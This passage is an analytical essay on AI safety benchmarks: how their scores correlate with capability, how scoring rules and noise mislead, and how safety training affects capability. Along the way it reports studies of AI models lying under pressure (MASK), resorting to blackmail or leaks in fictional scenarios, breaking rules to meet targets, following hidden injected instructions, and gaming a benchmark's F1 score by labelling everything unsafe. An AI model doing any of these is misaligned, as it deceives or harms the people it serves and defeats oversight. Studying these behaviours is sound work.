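Chance alone can produce a correlation like −0.64. Two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about one time in seven. The team also drew random groups of seven from its 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction, which is roughly the share unrelated scores would give.

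If two scores are unrelated, Spearman's correlation over n models still scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). This is 0.41 for seven models, 0.20 for the 26 chat models in Ren and colleagues' panel, and 0.16 for 40 models. With 26 models, an unrelated benchmark could easily land anywhere between −0.4 and +0.4, so the 40% line is roughly where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The high correlations from 2024 are too large to explain by chance. The usual approximation gives TruthfulQA's 81.2% a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.9. The low correlations are much less certain, and Discrim-Eval's 33.2% is compatible with anything from about zero to above 0.6. Both intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent and eight of the 26 were sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5.

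The result on blackmail and leaks needs the most care. The test consists of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model can resort to blackmail or leak information. Among the original 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do so more often, so the correlation between capability and avoiding these actions was −0.44 (−0.45 if capability is rescaled over the larger panel). The team then added 19 newer models in two batches. The correlation was +0.54 for the first six, +0.01 for the next 13, and −0.16 for all 40 models together. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data are compatible with both no change and a change of sign, and they don't establish that the problem is fading in newer models. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the shift, since groups of 21 with the original mix typically gave −0.17.

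### The scoring rule

R-Judge also shows how much depends on the scoring rule. The audit used 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 benign. Specificity is the share of benign records that a model calls benign, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it calls unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1, the benchmark's official score, combines recall with precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Across the same 20 models, the scores had these correlations with capability tests:

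| R-Judge score | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |

Using the same answers from the same models, a team that reported F1 would conclude that R-Judge is close to a capability test, while a team that reported specificity would conclude that it is independent of capability.

Balanced accuracy tracks MMLU closely, even though neither of the two scores it averages does. The likely reason is that specificity and recall depend heavily on how readily a model labels records unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B had a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means that it called nearly every record unsafe and had almost perfect recall. Averaging the two scores cancels out most of this bias, so balanced accuracy mainly reflects how well a model tells safe records from unsafe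 ones, and stronger models are better at that.

F1 has a further flaw. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571 = 0.527, so its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Labelling every record unsafe earns a higher F1 on R-Judge than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best specificity, 0.97, but its F1 was only 0.702. An AI agent rewarded for raising R-Judge's F1 could therefore beat several of these models by training one to label every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy would give that model 0.5, the same as guessing.

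Benchmark creators seldom give an outside justification for their scoring rules. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 79%, the main or only result is a share of passes and failures, which counts a trivial failure the same as a grave one. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. They also point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. When a safety score correlates with capability, the correlation is therefore with whatever the score counts, which may differ from the harm people care about.

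### Noise that looks like independence

Every test score contains some random error, from the choice of questions, the phrasing of prompts or the randomness in a model's answers. This error pulls correlations towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then

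observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The errors add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, but they widen the spread of each score. Because a correlation is the covariance divided by those spreads, the errors pull it toward zero. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a reasonable guide for rank correlations.

Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability. The capability score has a reliability of 0.9, and the safety benchmark is short and noisy, with a reliability of 0.5. Researchers would then observe

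0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54

which looks like a moderate link. A true correlation of 0.6 would come out at about 0.40, right at the line below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. A developer who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could simply use fewer questions.

Reliability also depends on the panel. If random error moves scores by about 3 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. On a panel of similar models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same test's reliability falls to 0.5. Correlations on a panel of closely matched frontier models will therefore tend to look weaker, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

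Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its questions in half, correlating the two half-scores across models, and adjusting for the full test being twice as long. When the audit team did this, R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and both capability tests had reliabilities of 0.96 or more, so random choice of questions can't explain why these benchmarks disagreed. The blackmail-and-leaks test, which has only two kinds of scenario to compare, had a reliability of 0.70. Assuming a reliability of 0.98 for capability, a correlation of −0.44 between that test and capability would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.53. These reliabilities don't account for variation between repeated runs of the models.

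Some tests have almost no variation left to measure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran InjecAgent on 12 recent models, with 50 cases each. Ten models never fell for an attack, while Grok 4.20 fell for one in 2% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 42%. Any rank correlation between those results and capability would mostly reflect where Llama 4 Maverick stands.

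Errors that two tests share can instead inflate a correlation. In the audit, AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test after adjustment for capability, and OpenAI models graded both. When the team replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to +0.67, so shared grading was probably not the main cause. A high correlation is also unsurprising because both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

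### Which capabilities, and which kind of safety

Ren and colleagues' twelve capability tests consist of questions with short answers. Scores on such questions only partly predict how well a model works as an agent, which requires planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. The audit team measured this with 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user over several turns. Across 20 models, the combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at +0.60 with success on these tasks.

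A correlation of 0.60 between two measures of capability leaves a lot of room. Suppose a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with the knowledge tests. Its correlation with task success must then lie in the range

0.8 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.48 ± 0.48

that is, anywhere from 0 to 0.96. The benchmark could be a capability test by one standard and independent of capability by the other.

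Replacing the benchmark with just any test that involves tools doesn't solve the problem either. In a pilot, the audit team tried a well-known benchmark of function calling, the skill of issuing correctly formed commands to software, and found that it rewarded strict syntax. The source of the scores also affects the results. In an exploratory principal component analysis, MMLU's weight was 0.42 with developers' published scores and 0.74 when the team measured all models itself under one procedure.

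The method of combining the tests probably matters less. A commenter on the forum post accompanying Ren and colleagues' paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they hadn't used a plain average. A member of the team replied that an average would probably give very similar results.

Safety tests can also disagree with one another. Li and colleagues ran four agent-safety tests on 12 models and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, whereas four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the tests agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and on a test of misconduct under performance pressure, but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of misconduct under pressure but followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case.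 A correlation between capabilities and one of these tests therefore can't be taken as a correlation with agent safety in general.

### Harmless because incapable

An agent can avoid doing harm because it recognised the danger or because it couldn't do the task. Li and colleagues call the second case "security by incompetence". They found that 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they catalogued measure safety but not whether the agent was capable of the task. AgentHarm, for instance, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

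Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, built a benchmark that separates the two cases. They collected 700 moments from real smartphone use at which the next tap matters for safety, such as a subscription page that appears when the user only asked to download a song. At each moment, a model can act safely (by asking the user before paying), act unsafely (by tapping "subscribe"), or do nothing relevant to the decision. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest of the eight tested models at ordinary phone tasks, avoided unsafe actions 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.6%. However, AutoGLM chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Gemini.

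The published rates make it possible to calculate how each way of scoring the same behaviour correlates with general phone-use ability:

| Score | Ordinary correlation with ability | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything relevant | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Took the safe action | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Took the safe action, when it did anything relevant | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Did not take the unsafe action | −0.01 | 0.30 |

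A benchmark that only recorded whether harm occurred would look unrelated or weakly related to ability, because it would count weak models as safe when they were merely unable to cause harm. The two kinds of correlation also differ a great deal, mainly because AutoGLM is far weaker than the other models. Eight models are too few to show which correlation is better. Tang and colleagues' main conclusion, that inability is a separate outcome from safe choice, doesn't depend on these correlations.

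*The MASK Benchmark* applies the same idea to honesty. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for example a request for a press statement on behalf of someone who would prefer a different number. The researchers give the model this prompt, then ask it neutrally about the same fact three times, adding two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts a definite claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. A model can therefore be honest or dishonest whether or not its beliefs are accurate.

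The team tested 30 models, and none of those it reports was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models in its summary, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Two checks support the method. The automatic verdict matched the human label on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. When the team later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

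The separation is not perfect, because the honesty score is one minus the lying rate over all examples, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie. Larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in half of the examples and lies in 40% of those, while a large model has one in 90% and lies in 30% of those. Their overall lying rates are 20% and 27%, so the small model looks more honest even though it lies more often when it has a belief. This may account for part of the −59.9% correlation between honesty and training compute. The team also calculates lying rates that exclude examples without a consistent belief, which are better for comparing models of different sizes.

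### Differences between developers, and cause and effect

A correlation across a panel of models from different developers mixes the effects of capability with differences in how the developers train their models. Suppose six models are ranked from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest. One developer's models rank 1, 2 and 3 for capability and 3, 2 and 1 for safety, and another's rank 4, 5 and 6 for capability and 6, 5 and 4 for safety. Within each developer, more capable models are less safe, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models the correlation is +0.54, because the second developer's models rank higher on both measures.

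The audit found large differences of this kind. The table shows the correlations between capability and two safety outcomes for the six developers with at least four models in the enlarged panel.

| Developer | Models | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail or leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
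| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

With four models, a perfect correlation in one direction or the other turns up by chance one time in twelve, so no single row is strong evidence. Three models from different companies had similar scores on the knowledge tests, but on avoiding blackmail and leaks o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. So the capability that MMLU and GPQA measure doesn't determine this behaviour. The audit can't show that the companies' safety training determines it either, because the models may also differ in abilities that the two tests miss.

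Release date can also confound the correlation. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have put more safety work into newer models. A safety score could then rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing. The commenter added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP, which was strongly negative in 2024, would start to turn positive. Someone who wanted a low correlation could also choose a panel with many specially treated models. A coauthor of the paper agreed that nobody should read the correlations as intrinsic or causal, and said the team did not claim they would hold for stronger models or for models with new safety techniques.

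The author suggests calculating correlations within one class of models that had similar training, or even within one family. That would remove much of the confusion but leave fewer models to compare, and the table above shows the problem with correlations over four or five models. Researchers would need many more models per family than most developers release.

For the same reasons, a benchmark's correlation can't show how a particular safety method affects capability. Each model in the panel is the product of hundreds of decisions, and no two models differ only in whether the method was used.

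### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Ren and colleagues' full analysis on 2026 models. The audit's enlarged panel comes closest, with 41 models from 12 developers, but it covers only two safety outcomes and two capability tests. Li and colleagues tested 2026 models on four safety benchmarks but did not correlate the scores with capability. They recommend publishing this correlation with every new agent-safety benchmark and comparing safety among models that are equally useful on ordinary tasks.

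Smaller comparisons suggest that newer and more capable models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents targets to meet in 40 scenarios and records whether they break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet them. Between older and newer models, the rate of serious violations fell in five product families and rose in four, with the largest increases for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on how they handle human rights in people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where higher scores are safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on harm. Comparing models within a family removes some of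 the differences between developers, though a developer may still change its safety training from one model to the next.

### Should safety researchers leave alone what scale will solve?

The most ambitious use of capabilities correlations is to decide what safety researchers should work on. In the post, Ren's team repeats its "bitter lesson" argument that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that stronger models will still have, and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. The team considers this urgent because if AI systems begin to automate AI research, there may be little computing power for safety, and using it on goals that amount to making models smarter would be a waste. It also fears that without a measurement, priorities will depend on what a popular person supports or a grantmaker finds exciting.

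The argument applies to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. The team exempts diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of ability. Even with this exemption, the argument has several weak points.

A correlation says nothing about the level of safety. Models could rank in exactly the same order on safety and capability while the best of them still failed a third of the time. Another commenter raised a related point about the slope, which Ren and colleagues mention alongside the correlation. For ordinary correlations,

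slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capabilities scores)

On a given panel, the spread of capabilities scores is the same for every benchmark, so the slope adds only the spread of the safety scores to what the correlation already shows. The commenter suggested reporting that spread directly. An author agreed that this was more natural and said the team hadn't thought very closely about the choice between slope and correlation. The author argued that if safety scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a targeted safety method will often produce a much larger gain than scaling does, even when the correlation is high. In that case, a high correlation is a poor reason to stop working on the problem.

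Funding the safety problems whose benchmarks correlate least with capabilities also favours badly measured problems. Noise, small panels of models and incapable models can all produce low correlations, so a funder who follows this rule will pick some real, persistent problems and some tests that measure very little. Checking a benchmark's reliability before acting on its correlation would catch many of those tests.

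The team acknowledges that correlations can also change as models improve. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but performance later rose with scale. Someone applying the rule to the early results would have ranked truthfulness high among the problems that scale would not solve. The team thought it reasonable to predict the same reversal for sycophancy.

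A safety score may rise in newer models because developers put more safety work into their strongest models. If so, moving researchers elsewhere could stop the rise. The commenter raised this objection, and it is the one I find hardest to answer.

 

Ren and colleagues' base models had no safety training, so their results partly separate the effect of scale from that of safety training. Among these models, scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS and QuALITY still rose with capability, so scale probably explains much of that rise. However, stronger base models resisted jailbreaks less, so any protection the stronger chat models have probably comes from safety training, and it would be risky to assume that the protection will continue without it.

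## Measuring what one safety method does to capabilities

A correlation across a panel can't isolate the effect of one safety method, but a paired test can. Researchers take one model, apply the method to a copy, and give both versions the same safety test and the same suite of capability benchmarks. The result is two numbers:

ΔS = safety score with the method − safety score without it

ΔC = capability score with the method − capability score without it

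A positive ΔC is a capability externality, and a negative ΔC is a safety tax.

The version "without the method" needs to be chosen carefully, because most safety methods train a model further, and any further training can change it. If a team mixes mathematics problems into its safety examples to protect the model's reasoning, a higher mathematics score may come from those problems. The fairest comparison is then with a copy that received the same extra training minus the safety part. Comparing only with the untouched model measures the combined effect of all the extra training and can't isolate the effect of the safety part.

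### Combining the two changes into one score

Suppose three methods each raise a safety score by 6 points. Method E also raises capability by 2 points, method F raises it by 0.1, and method G lowers it by 4. The table shows two ways of scoring them, explained below.

| Method | ΔS | ΔC | Ratio ΔS/ΔC | Residual, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +6 | +2 | 3 | 5 |
| F | +6 | +0.1 | 60 | 5.95 |
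| G | +6 | −4 | −1.5 | 8 |

The safety-capabilities ratio, taken literally, divides the change in safety by the change in capability, ΔC. F's ratio is twenty times E's, although the two methods differ by less than two points of capability. Measurement error makes the ratio even less reliable. Suppose ΔC has a standard error of one point, which is realistic for a test of 1,000 questions. If F's true effect is +0.1, researchers will measure a negative ΔC 46% of the time. A measured −0.1 turns the ratio from 60 into −60, and a measured zero leaves it undefined. E's effect is two standard errors from zero, but its 95% interval still runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points, so its ratio could be anything from 1.5 to 150. A method that lost 6 points of safety and 2 of capability would have the same ratio as E, which is 3.

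The residual is the part of the safety gain that the default trend doesn't explain:

residual = ΔS − β × ΔC

Here β is the slope of the trend, the number of points of safety that usually come with one point of capability among models that didn't receive the method. If β is 0.5, E's two points of capability would have brought one point of safety anyway, which leaves 5 of E's 6 points of safety. This result measures differential safety progress. It is far more stable than the ratio, because an error of one point in ΔC changes it by only half a point in this example.

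The slope β has to be estimated from a panel of models, so it has all the problems that panels have. If β could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, E's residual lies between 5.6 and 4.4. On tests where more capable models are usually less safe, β is negative, and a capability gain raises the residual. At a slope of −0.5, E's residual would be 7. This is consistent, because stronger models are harder to keep safe on such tests, but it could mislead someone who mainly wants to avoid externalities. G has the best residual in the table because the trend predicts less safety for a weaker model. The residual therefore measures whether safety improved more than it would have by default, and a reader still needs ΔC to know what happened to capability.

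Safety points aren't all equally valuable either. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines", so a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures but adds only 0.9 points. A residual measured in points would rank this improvement below one from 50% to 52%.

The third option is to plot the two scores against each other without combining them. Each method is drawn as an arrow from the model without it to the model with it. The arrow's slope is the ratio, and the residual is the height of its tip above a line of slope β through its starting point. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot of anomaly detection, the ordinary classifiers form the trend, and a method that improves detection without much gain in accuracy lies above it.

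For a single method, the best of the three options is the plot, or just the two changes with their intervals. The plot shows the direction and size of both changes, and with error bars it would show that F's effect on capability is indistinguishable from zero. A plot can't rank a thousand methods, so someone who needs one number per method should use the residual and print ΔC next to it.

### How many questions it takes

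The standard error of ΔC depends mostly on how many answers change. Give both versions the same n questions, and score each question +1 if only the version with the method gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is ΔC. Let f be the share of questions whose answers flip between right and wrong. The squared scores then average f, so their variance is f − ΔC², which is practically f when the change is small. This gives

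standard error of ΔC = √(f/n)

If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in score is √(0.10/1,000) = 0.01, or one point. A one-point gain then means that about 55 answers flipped from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 55 times 18% of the time, so a gain this small is weak evidence that the method improves capabilities.

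Statisticians usually ask for a test that detects a real change 80% of the time while raising a false alarm in only 5% of cases where nothing changed. To count as significant at the 5% level, a measured change must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the measurement to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true change must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true change therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors, so

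n = 2.80² × f/ΔC² = 7.85 × 0.10/0.01² ≈ 7,800 questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of this formula. The required number grows in proportion to the share of flips and with the inverse square of the change:

| Share of answers that flip | Questions to detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |
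| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

The share of flips varies between experiments. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, it was between 2.5% and 7.5% when researchers only inserted extra evidence. Retraining a model may well change more answers.

Many popular capability tests have too few questions to detect small effects. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the smallest change a test detects 80% of the time is 2.4 percentage points for GSM8K (1,319 questions), 4.0 for MATH-500 (a selection of 500 mathematics problems), 6.3 for the 198 hardest questions of GPQA, and 16 for AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition).

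Real comparisons show the same pattern. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in pairs on four benchmarks. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met the 80% standard. Of the ten gaps between two and five points, four failed to meet it, and every larger gap met it. Two versions of one model should agree more often than these separate models do, which makes a gap of a given size easier to detect. Kotawala also warns that the required number of questions is easy to miscalculate. Several common calculators return a figure for two separate groups of questions, and a user who then applies the usual reduction for paired data ends up with half the questions needed (515 instead of 1,028 in a worked example).

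Several things can make the true uncertainty larger than √(f/n).

The first is randomness in the answers. Most models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change even if the method has no effect. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Reducing the randomness would take less compute, but it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the error.

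Flips could also be correlated. For example, a method that makes a model more cautious about chemistry could flip many chemistry answers together, leaving fewer independent observations. Kotawala looked for this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. For one pair of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, accounting for differences between subjects raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

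The largest omission in most safety papers is probably the variation between training runs. A team that repeats a method with a different random seed gets a slightly different model. Suppose ΔC varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure). A team with one run and 7,800 questions then has a standard error of √(1² + 0.36²) = 1.06 points, and its chance of detecting a true one-point change drops from 80% to about 16%. Because most of the error comes from training, even with unlimited questions the team would need at least eight runs to get back to 80%.

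Showing that a method leaves capability unchanged is harder still. A result may fail to reach significance only because the test had too few questions. To claim that any effect is smaller than one point, a team needs the whole 95% interval to lie between −1 and +1 points. If the true effect is zero and a tenth of the answers flip between right and wrong, a test needs about 10,500 questions to have an 80% chance of producing such an interval, again before counting variation between runs.

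### The alignment bonus of 2022

The best-known report of a capability gain from alignment training is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, trained a "preference model" to predict these choices, and used its scores as rewards for training language models of different sizes.

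The team tested the models on MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, two versions of ARC and TriviaQA, which cover knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models scored much worse after alignment training, an effect the team called "alignment taxes", while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters showed an "alignment bonus". When given no worked examples, these larger models beat the same models without alignment training on every test except TriviaQA. The team answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models.

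The bonus depends heavily on how the models are compared. When the prompt included a few worked examples, models with and without preference training did equally well. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the test expects, so preference training may have taught the models much the same thing without adding knowledge or skill. The format of multiple-choice questions also affected the results, because listing the options in the prompt tended to help large models and hurt small ones, which exaggerates the contrast between them.

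The experiment with computer code gave a similar result. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code and gave them the same preference training, whose conversations contained almost no code. The large models then did better on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and the small ones did worse. The gain was modest, and a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the model with preference training. The method had a capability externality when measured against an ordinary base model, but a developer could have gotten the same ability by writing a prompt.

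"Side effect" may not be the right term for this bonus, since half of the training data rewarded helpfulness, and people find capable models more helpful. Training on the harmlessness data alone would be a cleaner test.

Bai and colleagues warn that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. In their data, a paired test on a small model would have given the opposite sign from one on a large model. This matters for anyone who tests many methods on small models, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did.

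### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training them to solve hard problems this way often makes them more willing to help with harmful requests, so developers then use safety training to restore the refusals. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this safety training affects the models' capabilities in *Safety Tax*.

The study used three reasoning models that other teams had built from an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct. It trained each one with five passes through 1,000 safety examples, drawn from one of two sets. The first set, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The second comes from *SafeChain* (2025), a dataset whose safe answers include long reasoning. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by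 another model.

| Model | Safety data | Harmful score (%) | GPQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 60.4 → 0.8 | 58.6 → 35.4 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 51.5 |
| DeepSeek 32B | DirectRefusal | 50.7 → 6.3 | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| DeepSeek 32B | SafeChain | 50.7 → 42.1 | 55.6 → 54.5 |
| LIMO 32B | DirectRefusal | 29.5 → 1.2 | 49.5 → 34.8 |
| LIMO 32B | SafeChain | 29.5 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 41.4 |

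For s1.1-32B, the team also averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500. DirectRefusal lowered this average from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered it to 56.3%. Sampling error cannot explain the loss from DirectRefusal, which was 43 points on MATH-500 alone. The model probably learned to stop thinking because it was trained on 1,000 examples with the same brief thought.

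These results also show the weakness of the residual, which rises when a method reduces capabilities. With a slope of 0.5, DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B would score 59.6 + 0.5 × 30.9 = 75 points, which is more than its raw safety gain, even though it halved the model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but this is too strong for the milder cases. DeepSeek 32B with SafeChain lost 1.0 point, which is two questions out of 198. LIMO 32B with SafeChain became worse on both measures, so there was no trade-off.

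Studies disagree about whether the method reduces capabilities. *SafeChain* tested its data on two smaller DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It reported that the models became safer, kept their performance in mathematics and coding, and may even have improved on MATH-500, while another safety dataset, WJ-40K, made them worse at both. How well the data match the model may partly explain the difference. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's answers, and DeepSeek 32B also lost the least capability in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. A result from one model family may therefore not hold for another.

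### Methods that try to avoid the tax

Later work has tried to reduce the capabilities lost in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides these methods into those that improve the safety data and those that change the training algorithm, for example by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

Some teams let the model write its own training data. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a manipulative prompt as it would to the same request without the manipulation. This reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks. They argue that using the model's own responses avoids the loss of capability that outdated training data can cause. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes steering a model towards refusing, so that it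 writes out its own safety reasoning, and then training it on the result. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this gave better safety than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with "comparable reasoning". That comparison doesn't give ΔC because its reference is another safety method, not the untouched model.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller set of paired results, including a capability gain. The method first trains a model on 100 examples of safety reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. At each step, the algorithm calculates one direction of change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety direction that would harm reasoning.

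The table gives their results, with the ratio and the residual calculated from them, again assuming a slope of 0.5. For the three smaller models, safety is the average of eight scores and capability is the average score on five tests (AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU). For the largest model, the safety score comes from a benchmark that also checks the model's reasoning, and the capability score is MMLU.

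| Parameters | Safety | Capability | ΔC | Ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 | +1.45 | 36 | 51.0 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | −0.68 | −72 | 49.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | +0.49 | 68 | 33.2 |
| 671 billion | 47.1 → 78.4 | 86.6 → 85.3 | −1.34 | −23 | 32.0 |

(The paper prints a safety average of 65.80 for the untouched 14-billion model, but its eight scores average 60.80.)

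The ratio varies from −72 to 68, although the method had roughly the same effect each time, raising safety a great deal and barely changing capability. The residual is close to the safety gain in every row, so even a badly wrong slope would make little difference here.

The smallest model's measured capability gain is weak evidence of a real improvement. It comes from 11 more correct answers out of 164 on HumanEval and one more out of 30 on AIME, while scores on MATH-500 and MMLU fell. The average weights each test equally, so if a tenth of the answers on every test change between right and wrong, the 30 AIME problems contribute about 70% of its variance. The standard error of the average is then at least 1.4 points, and the changes for the three smaller models are within about one standard error of zero. The largest model's loss is more likely to be real, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions,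 if the team used all of them.

The gain also can't be attributed to the safety part of the training, because the model trained on reasoning problems too. When Sun and colleagues left those problems out for the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 90.6% on MATH-500 and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 92.8% and 39.8% for the original model. Safety training alone seems to have reduced capabilities, with the reasoning problems partly offsetting the loss.

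Other recipes in the same study mostly lowered capability. Sun and colleagues report results for seven recipes, counting their own method and its warm-up stage separately, at three model sizes. The average capability score fell in 18 of the 21 cases, by as much as 9.0 points. The cases aren't independent, because all the recipes at a given size are compared with the same untouched model, but if the true effects were zero, the split would probably be more even.

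#### Definitions that hide a gain

The way this literature defines the tax leaves no room for an externality. Sun and colleagues define it as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

A method that raised the reasoning score by ten points would have a tax of zero, exactly like a method that left it unchanged. Their algorithm has the same asymmetry. Writing s for the safety direction and r for the reasoning direction, it replaces s with

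s − (min(0, s·r)/|r|²) × r

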